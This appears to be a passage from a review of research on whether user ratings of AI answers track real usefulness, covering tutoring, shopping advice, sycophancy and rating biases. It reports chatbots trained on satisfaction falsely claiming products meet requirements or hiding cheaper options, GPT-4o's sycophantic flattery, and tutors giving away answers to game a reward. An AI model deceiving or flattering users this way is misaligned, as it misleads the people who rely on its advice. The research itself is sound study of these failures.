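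The experts favored Anthropic's models, particularly the Opus ones, and their scores separated most pairs of tutors. But a statistical test found no sign that the 12 tutors differed in how much their students learned (p = 0.755). Northcutt and colleagues write that some models with poor expert scores still produced gains on the level of human tutoring. The Opus models ranked first, sixth and tenth in learning gains.

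The experts may still have been right about teaching, because they judged plans and practice problems written before the lesson, not the live replies that took up most of the hour. A tutor can write a well-organised plan and then teach it badly, or make up for a weak plan by responding well to the student's questions.

The experts' judgements did agree with one measure from the lessons. Students could press a button to dispute the marking of a practice answer, and they did so less often with tutors whose problems the experts preferred (a rank correlation of 0.77). Students of GPT-5.4 mini disputed the marking of about 11% of the mathematics problems they answered, the highest rate for any tutor. Yet their average gain across both subjects was 13.0 points, close to the average for all 12 tutors.

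Northcutt and colleagues don't report a correlation between the experts' scores and learning gains. Even if they did, a weak one would be hard to interpret because the gains are so noisy. The 12 average gains have a standard deviation of about 1.33 points. Judging by the confidence intervals, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 points among equally good tutors. Since variances add, a rough estimate of the real differences is:

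real standard deviation = √(1.33² − 1.2²) ≈ 0.57 points

If that is right, even a perfect expert ranking of the tutors by true teaching ability would have a correlation of only about 0.43 (0.57 / 1.33) with the measured gains. With 12 tutors, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real relation between what experts prefer and what students learn. Its results do suggest that any differences among these tutors were small compared with the benefit of having a tutor at all.

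Before the second test, students also rated how helpful the conversation had been for their learning, from 1 to 5. The highest-rated AI tutor averaged 4.33, significantly higher than six of the other 11, while Gemma 4 31B averaged about 3.7. The ratings, like the experts' scores, showed differences between tutors that the tests did not. Students may have been responding to something that matters to them but doesn't affect their score, such as pleasant conversation, or they may have noticed real differences that the tests were too noisy to detect.

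Recognised teaching techniques weren't a good guide to the gains either. The researchers used a program to check transcripts for six behaviours that earlier research recommends, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. Human tutors used them least often, yet their students learned as much as the other students. But the human tutors were speaking and the AI tutors were typing, so a program that looks for certain words and message lengths may have missed some of what the humans did.

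### Reply length and reply speed

The researchers don't report how the length of replies related to learning. The nearest measure is the last column of the table, which gives the share of sessions in which the tutor wrote a long solution after a student's reply. A rough calculation gives a rank correlation of about −0.2 between that share and the learning gain, which could easily be due to chance. The measure is also crude, because a tutor that wrote one long message in an hour counts the same as one that wrote 20. The team has published its data, so others could compare actual word counts with the gains.

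They did study how quickly the tutors replied. In mathematics, students whose tutor took ten seconds longer per reply sent 5.2 fewer messages. Students who sent ten more messages solved 0.52 more practice problems at the first attempt, and those who solved ten more problems gained 5.6 more points. All three associations were statistically significant in mathematics, but none was in verbal reasoning, where students sent fewer and longer messages.

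Quick replies appear to have only a tiny effect on learning, although Northcutt and colleagues suspect that they help explain why some tutors with low expert scores taught so well. Multiplying their own figures for the three steps (5.19 × 0.052 × 0.562) gives about 0.15 points of learning gain for replies that arrive ten seconds sooner, or 4% of one test question. Across the 12 tutors, reply time and learning gain were almost uncorrelated. GPT-5.5 Pro was the slowest, at 31 seconds per reply, and had the second-highest gain.

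The associations may not be causal either. Students who are learning quickly probably solve more practice problems, so their larger gains could be a cause of the extra practice or a result of it. Reply time is the time taken to produce the whole message, which is longer for longer messages, so some of the apparent benefit of speed could come from shorter replies. The study doesn't separate the effects of speed and length.

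### Longer replies to confused students

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* provides the most direct evidence about the length of tutoring replies. It uses records from a university course on AI in which students used GPT-4o mini for help with programming assignments. From 16,851 exchanges, the researchers selected 1,718 in which a student was still confused by an earlier reply, then looked at the length of the next reply and what the student wrote after it.

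These replies were long, averaging 442 words. Each extra 100 words was associated with 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding (95% confidence interval 11% to 28%). Students showed understanding after 11.7% of all these replies, and 20% lower odds would reduce that to about 9.6%. Between the shortest quarter of replies and the longest, the share of students who showed understanding fell from 16.2% to 6.1%, and the share who were still confused rose from 20.8% to 30.1%.

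The researchers suggest that a confused student may struggle to find the important point in a long reply because the extra text adds to cognitive load, the demand on working memory. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that struggling students received longer replies. The statistical model accounted for repeated results from the same student but not for question difficulty, so the figures don't show that shorter replies would have helped.

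The researchers also defined "understanding" loosely. They counted it when a student wrote something like "got it", but also when the student moved on to a new topic without expressing confusion, and some of those students may have given up. A sensible follow-up question on the same topic did not count unless the student also showed understanding, and a longer reply gives students more to ask about. The researchers also had to leave out 194 cases where the student wrote nothing more, and some of those students may have left because they had what they needed. None of this readily explains why more students stayed confused after long replies, so that result is the better evidence of a problem.

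An AI model applied these labels, and two people who checked a sample mostly agreed with it about who was confused and who had understood. But nobody tested what the students knew. To find out whether shorter replies help, researchers would have to randomly give students with the same difficulty either a short or a long explanation, then test them without AI. The experiment in which people spotted errors best after medium-length explanations came closer, but it was small and didn't measure learning.

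According to the paper's review of earlier work, several studies found that learners prefer feedback of only a few sentences. In a study it cites by Alsaiari and colleagues, students found feedback with praise, encouragement and emojis more helpful than neutral feedback, and it made them less angry and discouraged. But it didn't necessarily improve their work, and they were less likely to read all of it because it was longer. In the programming course, encouraging language had no detectable association with understanding.

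Cutting replies indiscriminately could also remove the parts that help. After adjusting for length, the odds of understanding were about twice as high when a reply contained an example, a comparison or an analogy. Only 90 of the 1,718 replies contained one, so the size of this difference is uncertain, and it could have the same hidden causes as the association with length. If examples do help, a tutor could explain more in fewer words by replacing several paragraphs of general explanation with one good example.

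## Shopping advice: rewarding satisfaction before or after the result is known

A shopper who takes a chatbot's advice and buys a television for its 8K resolution finds out on the first evening whether the advice was right. But websites usually ask for a rating when the chat ends, before the shopper knows. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some chatbots on satisfaction at the end of the chat, as in ordinary RLHF, and others on satisfaction after the customer had seen how the purchase turned out.

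### Foresight value and hindsight value

A customer who has just finished a chat can only rate what they expect to happen. Liang and colleagues call this expectation the *foresight value*. The *hindsight value* is what the customer's decision is likely to lead to, judged without relying on what the chatbot said. In simplified form:

foresight value = Σ (how likely the customer thinks each outcome is × value of that outcome)

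hindsight value = Σ (how likely each outcome is, given the products × value of that outcome)

A chat affects both sums by influencing what the customer buys. It also changes the customer's beliefs, which enter only the first sum, the foresight value. A chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value either by helping the customer choose better or by making a poor choice look good.

Suppose a customer needs 8K and none of the three televisions on offer has it. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing, which we can value at 0. If it claims that one of them has 8K, the customer may become 90% sure and buy it. If a suitable television has a value of 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value is −1. Training on ratings given at the end of the chat therefore rewards the false claim. In one such case, the chatbot that Liang and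 colleagues trained in the ordinary way said that two of the televisions had 8K, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

Sending real televisions to thousands of customers would be slow and expensive, so the researchers had a language model predict the outcomes. The predictions don't have to be perfect, as long as the model making them doesn't rely on the chat. A wrong prediction may teach the chatbot something false, but the chatbot can't earn a higher reward by causing the mistake. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping too early shrinks towards zero as the evaluator looks further ahead. The proof doesn't cover errors in the simulation.

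### Scoring a purchase

In the shopping task, the customer chose among three versions of a product, such as a laptop or a refrigerator, and had one absolute requirement. The chatbot could see eight features of each version, though some were listed only as "not specified". The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. Customers therefore had no way to check the chatbot's answers, unlike the evaluators in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, who could have caught more errors by checking more carefully.

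Liang and colleagues scored each decision with a simple rule. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable item scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores:

utility = lowest price of any suitable option / price paid

In one example, the customer needed an 8K television. Televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) both had 8K resolution, while the resolution of B ($1,010) was not specified.

| Decision | Utility |
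|---|---|
| Buy C | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| Buy A | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Buy nothing | 0 |
| Buy B, if it turns out not to have 8K | −1 |

The chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction said that B had 8K and was the cheapest choice, and the customer bought it. The one trained with hindsight recommended C.

The rule is crude. A customer who pays twice as much as necessary still scores 0.5, which counts as better than keeping the money, and the rule ignores every feature except the required one. But the score doesn't depend on the customer's opinion of the chat, so the two can be compared.

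### Happy simulated customers, bad purchases

All the preferences used in training came from Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, rather than from people. The model played a customer, decided what to buy and chose which of two shops' chatbots had given more satisfactory service. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for each task. In the main hindsight version, the simulated customer learned whether its purchase met the requirement before comparing the chatbots.

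The chatbots were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for one of them, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | End of chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| | After the result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | End of chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
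| | After the result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When training used feedback from the end of the chat, the simulated customers were almost as satisfied as the scale allowed, but on average they would have been much better off buying nothing. Reinforcement learning made this worse than direct preference optimisation did, possibly because it keeps generating and scoring new replies, which gives it more chances to find claims that please the customer.

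The quality of the simulated outcomes made a fairly small difference. When the small chatbot's own model predicted the outcomes instead of the 70-billion-parameter one, utility after reinforcement learning was 0.12 rather than 0.18, still far above −0.71. The researchers found the same general pattern when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

Some of the effect carried over to tasks outside shopping. On one set of questions, Llama-3-8B correctly judged whether an answer contained invented information 57% of the time before training. Its accuracy fell to 50% after ordinary training on shopping conversations and was 58% after hindsight training.

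### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person got a shopping scenario that required a certain feature and could ask one of the chatbots about that feature, the price or both. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating (the *hindsight rating*). Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

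| | Ordinary preference training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. But the difference in utility was large. Judging by the averages and the spread of the scores, roughly half of the people with the ordinary chatbot bought something unsuitable, compared with about one in ten with the other.

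People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better decisions (p = 0.0005), but there was no significant relation for the ordinary chatbot (p = 0.47). This suggests that customers can judge advice fairly well at the end of a chat if the information is mostly true, and that their ratings become less useful once a chatbot has been trained to raise them.

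The study had 200 participants but only ten scenarios, and the researchers generated the chatbots' replies beforehand, so people in the same scenario who asked the same thing would have read much the same text. The significance tests treat the participants' results as independent, which probably makes the findings look more certain than they are. But the hindsight-trained chatbot consistently did better across the scenarios, and the differences are too large to dismiss.

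To check whether the simulated customer was realistic, another study had thirty people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the simulated customer's preference in all ten. That is encouraging, but if the majority would agree in only about 75% of scenarios overall, it would still agree in all ten about one time in 20. Majority votes also don't show how much individual customers disagree.

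The purchases in the main study were imaginary, and the models are very weak by current standards. The researchers also didn't vary the length of the replies, so their results are about false expectations rather than length. The same mechanism could still apply to length. If a long answer makes people more confident without helping them spot mistakes, as Steyvers and colleagues found, it raises foresight value much as an exaggerated product description does.

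### What the customer still doesn't find out

Hindsight helps only with consequences the customer sees. Liang and colleagues describe a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) both had them, and it was not specified whether C ($584) did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A and learned that it had adjustable racks, but not that B had them too and was $180 cheaper.

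The utility of that purchase was 770 / 950 = 0.81, so the customer still did much better than someone who bought a dishwasher without the right racks. But the feedback would not discourage the chatbot from concealing B. In the study with people, those who bought nothing also got no further information. If the chatbot had wrongly told them that nothing was suitable, they would have had no reason to lower their second rating.

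The researchers also tried giving the simulated customer all the hidden information, a method they call oracle hindsight. A shop could do this fairly easily, since it has the full product list. It is much harder in medicine or law, where perhaps nobody knows what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.

### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

A version of this problem reached a great many users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with people to please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, four days after starting to release it.

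OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

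The tests before release had much the same weakness as the training. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reactions. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help when people discover that they followed bad advice, but it will help less when they never find out, like the customer with the dishwasher, or when flattery keeps them satisfied for months.

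### Rewarding the whole conversation

Another way to look past the first impression is to reward a reply for what happens in the rest of the conversation. In ordinary preference training, a question to the user can score badly because it doesn't yet answer anything, even if it leads to a better answer two messages later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried to correct this by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible reply. A language model played the user, and the researchers scored each simulated conversation as follows:

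reward = success at the task − penalty for length + engagement score

The reward for a reply was the average over several continuations. Success meant, for example, a working final program or a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The penalty grew with the number of tokens in the conversation, up to a limit, so it roughly corresponds to the effort of reading in the invented example at the start. An AI judge scored engagement.

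In one case, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote a complete program immediately, but it also converted everything to lower case and removed common words without asking. The trained model first asked what the user wanted, and the program it wrote afterwards passed all the tests. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the original model's reply, which looked more complete, but the reward based on simulated continuations was much higher for the trained model's question.

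Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model (Llama-3.1-8B), the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model. People using it also finished 10.4% sooner than those using the original and 15.6% sooner than those using the instructed model, which asked too many unnecessary questions.

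In this study, satisfaction and time saved improved together, so what people like and what helps them don't always conflict. The time saved is a real outcome, although everyone had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, which limited how much time they could save. The improvement in the documents is less certain because participants rated their own. The study can't show how much of the benefit came from shorter replies, because the training also changed what the assistant asked.

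On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But asking more often also meant that it gave a direct answer to only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%.

### Longer replies and lost conversations

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that long replies can harm the rest of a conversation. A simulated user gave models the instructions for tasks such as writing a program, solving a word problem or summarising documents, one piece at a time. The study tested fifteen models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, they scored 39% lower than when they got all the instructions at once.

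One cause seems to be answering too soon. On the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the final fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and Laban and colleagues found that models often kept using their wrong guesses after the user had supplied the facts.

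The researchers also ran each task ten times with each model and sorted the ten conversations by the average length of the model's replies. They compared each model only with itself on the same task, so model strength and task difficulty cannot explain the differences. Conversations with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and those with the longest scored 35.6. Longer replies went with lower scores on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, turning requests into commands for other software, the score rose from 41.5 with the shortest replies to 50.8 with the longest.

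Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which then confuse the model. But failure may also raise the average length of replies. On four of the tasks, a conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so unsuccessful conversations went on longer, and on several tasks answers tended to grow with each new attempt. To settle the question, researchers would have to limit the length of replies from the start. The simulation also had no human users, so it doesn't show how long replies affect readers.

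### Better-rated advice, the same donations

The shopping study had a correct choice, but other advice concerns decisions with no correct answer. For those decisions, researchers can measure only whether the advice changed what people did. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, told participants that they had a chance of winning £97 and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some participants discussed the question by text with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

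| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Words written by the adviser | 525 | 64.5 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed what the person planned | 87% | 47% | – |

People rated the AI advisers as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and their advice as much better. The differences were around 0.9 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating of an AI adviser would be higher than one of a human adviser about three times in four. Yet donations did not differ significantly among the three groups.

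The simplest explanation is that the AI and human advisers recommended much the same thing. When they suggested an amount, the average was £36.7 for the AI and £35.9 for the humans, although the AI wrote eight times as much and gave more facts and reasons, which people appreciated. The AI also seems to have adapted to the person it was talking to, because when the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave everything to the charity in all 20 attempts.

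By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with AI advice lowering the average donation by as much as £10 compared with no advice, or raising it by as much as £1, so they don't prove that AI advice has no effect. Maier and colleagues also can't say whether anyone made a better decision, because a larger donation is better for the charity but not necessarily what the donor wants on reflection. They didn't vary message length separately from the other differences between the AI and human advisers, so we don't know how much of the higher rating came from longer messages.

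AI can change how much people donate when it is told to raise money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chatted with either an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). They also rated the AI higher on seven things that might encourage giving, such as stirring emotion and explaining what a donation would achieve. In this experiment, higher ratings went with larger donations. Unlike this AI, the advisers in the other study were told only to discuss the decision.

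### Training on measured results

Liang and colleagues changed when customers give a rating but still trained on the rating. A more direct approach is to reward the measured result. The 2026 examples of this come mostly from tutoring, where a test gives a score within minutes.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained AI tutors on how much a simulated student learned about mathematics. The student was a small language model that made real mistakes instead of acting confused. It attempted a problem 16 times before the lesson and 16 times after, and the tutor's reward was based on:

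gain = (share right after − share right before) / (1 − share right before)

If the student got 25% right before the lesson and 55% after, the gain is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4. The division makes progress on a hard problem count as much as progress on an easy one.

An earlier system had tested the simulated student on the problem it had just discussed, with the tutor's words still in view. The easiest way for the tutor to raise that score was to state the answer. Macina and colleagues therefore tested the student on a new version of the problem and hid the tutor's messages, leaving only the student's own. Stating the answer no longer raised the score, but the tutor still did it in 61% of conversations because it didn't lower the score either. The researchers had to add a rule that penalised any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or said something false.

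The tutor also stopped gradually withdrawing its help, a technique good teachers use when, for example, they set work for the student to do alone. Training removed this technique because its benefits appear over many problems, and each training conversation covered only one. But the tutor learned to ask students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, although this was not part of the reward.

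We don't yet know whether these tutors help people learn more, because the researchers evaluated them with other AI models as students and judges. In one of the main results, a model trained to score teaching scored the largest tutor's reply above a human teacher's 89% of the time. This is a predicted preference, so it has the weakness that the training was supposed to avoid. *StudentSim* (2026) goes further with a chess tutor. A simulated student, trained on records of real players, gets advice about a bad move and tries again, and a chess program measures how much the move improved. The resulting tutor also did better in a study with people, though the paper presents it only as a proof of concept.

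Simulated students are popular because real results are slow and difficult to collect. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to collect something close to real results with a browser extension. The extension asked people to rate a conversation with an AI when it ended, and again when a related email arrived, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations from eight participants, but only 71 got both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

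Of the 40 ratings of trust that changed, 32 went down. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on ChatGPT's description, and later learned that the policy had been repealed. The drop in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), but it was one of five such tests, and the 71 pairs of ratings came from only eight people. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, and they didn't train a model on the ratings.

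The extension also shows how much a company would need to know about its users. To connect advice with its results, it had to read emails and record the websites people visited. Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept the browsing record on the user's computer and asked permission each time before collecting part of it. This is a sensible safeguard, but it leaves gaps in the data, and people who refuse may differ from those who agree. Tutoring systems can also need a lot of user data. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system that adapted to each student got an average reward of 0.942, compared with 0.843 for a version that couldn't use past students' records.

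Even complete data would be noisy. How well a holiday goes, for example, depends on the weather as well as the itinerary, and a person can compare two answers side by side but follow only one. Liang's two chatbots differed so much in utility, by 0.59, that about 25 customers with each would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the difference had been 0.05, with scores varying as widely, the same test would have needed about 3,500 customers with each. Companies with hundreds of millions of users could test that many to compare two finished models. Scoring individual replies during training is much harder, because each reply leads to only one result, which often nobody records.

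Developers could limit these costs by measuring results only where they are quick and clear, such as a returned purchase or a program that fails its tests, and using ratings for the rest. But returns are also an incomplete measure, since the customer with the $950 dishwasher would have kept it.

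## What ratings respond to besides usefulness

Developers will keep relying on ratings where results are slow to arrive or hard to observe, so it matters what besides usefulness influences them. As noted earlier, long explanations raise readers' confidence without improving their judgement, and shoppers rate bad advice highly until they see how the purchase turned out. Ratings also depend on what people expected of the model, how fluently it writes, how the answer appears on the screen and which question raters are asked.

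### Expectations

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 Americans one of six language models and misled two thirds of them about which one it was. Before starting, each person saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw the page for the model they were about to use. Another third saw a stronger model's page, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5, and the rest saw a weaker model's page.

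Everyone then did three tasks with the model: recreating a picture, drafting a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters. They rated the model before and after. Before the tasks, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on the model's actual quality (p = 0.0006), while the description had no detectable effect (p = 0.28).

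The researchers then looked at what went with a change in a person's rating. The table shows the correlations.

| | Change in rating for usefulness and ease of use | Change in rating for intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in confidence in working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The middle row is weaker evidence than it looks, because when people say a model exceeded their expectations, they are almost saying that their opinion of it rose. The bottom row avoids this problem because it concerns people's confidence in their own ability. The top row may understate the role of quality, because noisy scores can hide a real relation. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.30) with those of human raters, who agreed no better with each other. The scores were still good enough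 to separate the stronger models from the weaker ones.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data, including the votes behind public leaderboards, reflect raters' expectations at least as much as the model itself. This is broader than their experiment supports, because everyone in it saw a model's name. Expectations should matter less in Chatbot Arena's blind votes, unless voters recognise a model by its style. The result applies more directly to satisfaction surveys about a named product, where they recommend hiding the name or recording people's prior expectations.

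### Fluency and delivery

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises a study in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The users may have noticed the errors and lowered their ratings for them, but liked the style enough to make up the difference.

In a Penn State study, people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). But in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, people found accurate health information more credible than misinformation in every format, and presenting information as a chatbot's answer didn't make it more credible overall. The researchers suggest that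 distrust of algorithms may have cancelled out any advantage of the conversational style.

Votes can change even when an answer's wording doesn't. Chatbots normally display an answer gradually, as the model writes it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French Ministry of Culture website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly either generated a new answer or showed the old one all at once.

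The same 265 texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually on the screen and 29% when they appeared all at once. This is a difference of about 1.2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, slightly more than the lead of the much longer answers in MultiPref. Voters also judged the texts less complete and more superficial when they appeared all at once, and called them incorrect more often.

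Voters' preference for text that unfolds gradually has two likely explanations. People may give credit for work they can see, as in an earlier experiment where users of a travel website valued identical results more after watching the site search for them. Or gradual text may be easier to follow, in which case some of the preference could reflect a real benefit to the reader. The votes are not enough to distinguish these explanations. But voters who marked a text as incorrect because it appeared faster were mistaken, since speed doesn't affect correctness.

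Some answers took longer than usual because the companies' servers were busy, not because of anything in the text. Chen and colleagues found that these slower answers didn't win noticeably more or fewer votes, but each doubling of the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points. Voting between two answers doesn't measure a delay that affects both, so a site could become more tiresome to use without any change in its rankings.

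### Which question the rater answers

A person's choice may also depend on the question they are asked. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of chatbots as authorities on personal questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether to quit a job. An "oracle" decides for the user, while the alternative lays out options and considerations for the user to weigh.

Someone tired of thinking about a job offer may prefer a verdict even while recognising that a list of considerations would better help them think. Cheng and colleagues cite a large analysis of real conversations that found users can give higher ratings when a chatbot takes over a personal matter, for example by writing the exact words of a sensitive message.

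People may be less happy about treating a chatbot as an oracle when they look back on it. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, 52 people shared their chatbot histories, about 140,000 messages in all, and received an analysis of how they had used the chatbot. They had underestimated how often they treated it as an oracle, and many were surprised and unhappy about it, though the analysis may have prompted some of that unhappiness by drawing attention to the habit. The researchers also analysed messages from 1,015 people in a longer study and found that models biased towards a particular point of view led people to use them as oracles more often. So a model's behaviour can influence what users ask for, as well as how they rate the answer.

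Asking raters several questions is of limited help. In HUMAINE, a project run by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, people talk to two unnamed models about whatever they like. They then say which was better overall and on four dimensions: task performance, communication, flow of the interaction, and trust and ethics. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a single factor explains 65% of the variation in the five answers. Most people apparently form one general impression and let it influence their other answers. But in about 17% of the votes with a winner, the voter preferred the losing model on at least one dimension. These voters were also slightly less keen to use the winner again (4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.52 for those who found one model better all round).

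### The effort of reading

A rater who compares two answers has to read them but doesn't usually have to work with them. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the mental effort of working with AI answers by having 34 finance professionals do a complex valuation with GPT-4o. They distinguished *intrinsic load*, the effort the task itself requires, from *extraneous load*, the effort caused by how information is presented, for example when it is redundant or scattered. A program estimated both from the transcripts.

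People produced better work on the parts of the task where they used more of the AI's material (a coefficient of about 0.32 to 0.35). Extraneous load was associated with worse work (about −0.48), more strongly than intrinsic load was (−0.15). The strongest predictor of decline was the model moving to a different part of the task unprompted. Such unrequested extras can make an answer look thorough to someone who is only rating it. Less experienced professionals gained more from the AI's material but also lost more from extraneous load.

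These are associations, and people who were already confused may have had more disorganised conversations. The load figures also come from the text of the conversations, and nobody measured the participants' effort or asked them about it.

Shorter answers aren't always easier to understand. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 real conversations about money and health, nearly all with ChatGPT. They treated repeated requests, and requests for clarification after a misunderstanding, as signs of difficulty. Neither the length nor the readability of replies was consistently related to difficulty. In both money and health conversations, a more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests when replies were short, but this association weakened as replies got longer.

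People also had more trouble when they were learning, comparing options or asking for a personal analysis than when they were looking up a fact. So the link between longer replies and confusion in the programming course may be weak evidence about what happens when someone looks up an interest rate. But the two signs of difficulty are imperfect, because a user who gives up shows neither, and one who repeats a request may just want another version.

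If the right amount of information depends on the reader, developers need a way to test answers on different readers. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWSIM*, built a simulated user for this purpose. The system breaks a topic into concepts and records which ones must come before others. The simulated user starts with some of this knowledge and gains more when the assistant explains a concept well, but can't master a concept without the ones it depends on. Each concept mentioned in a turn adds to the load, and unfamiliar ones add more. When the load exceeds a fixed capacity, the user absorbs less. The overload score is:

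overload = average over all turns of (load / capacity), counting any turn above 1 as 1

If the capacity is 10 and the load in three turns is 5, 10 and 30, the score is (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.83.

Lee and colleagues compared the simulation with 705 sessions in which real people used assistants that differed in their teaching style or underlying model. When the human results clearly favored one of two assistants, the simulation favored the same one 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulation is therefore useful but far from a replacement for people. Most of the human measures were also ratings, and only the mathematics sessions included a test before and after. In the simulation, DeepSeek V4 taught beginners the most while Gemini 3.1 Pro served advanced users best, so a single ranking for all users would hide this difference.

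### The case for trusting ratings

A test measures only what its designer thought to include. An answer key for the Reddit question about bleach might check whether the reply said to rinse the eye, but give no credit for listing the symptoms that need medical attention. The raters could reward that list, as well as reassurance, which matters to someone who is afraid of going blind. Enjoyment can also have practical value if it brings a student back for another lesson, which a test after one hour of tutoring can't show. And nobody has written tests for many of the problems people bring to chatbots.

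HUMAINE provides the most extensive evidence in favour of raters' judgement. It covers 50,769 votes that picked a winner, from a project with 23,707 participants in the UK and the US and 51 models. Prolific used an AI model to score the conversations on features such as how well they achieved the user's goal and how much the assistant flattered the user. Wins by a more effective answer that was neither wordier nor more flattering were 2.49 times as common as wins by a less effective answer that was wordier or more flattering.

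The table shows how much each feature mattered after adjusting for the general strength of the models. The last column converts the odds ratio into the chance that an answer wins an otherwise even contest when it leads by one standard deviation on that feature.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1.31 | 57% |
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.28 | 56% |
| Fitting the user's situation | 1.21 | 55% |
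| Flattery | 1.12 | 53% |
| Wordiness | 0.96 | 49% |

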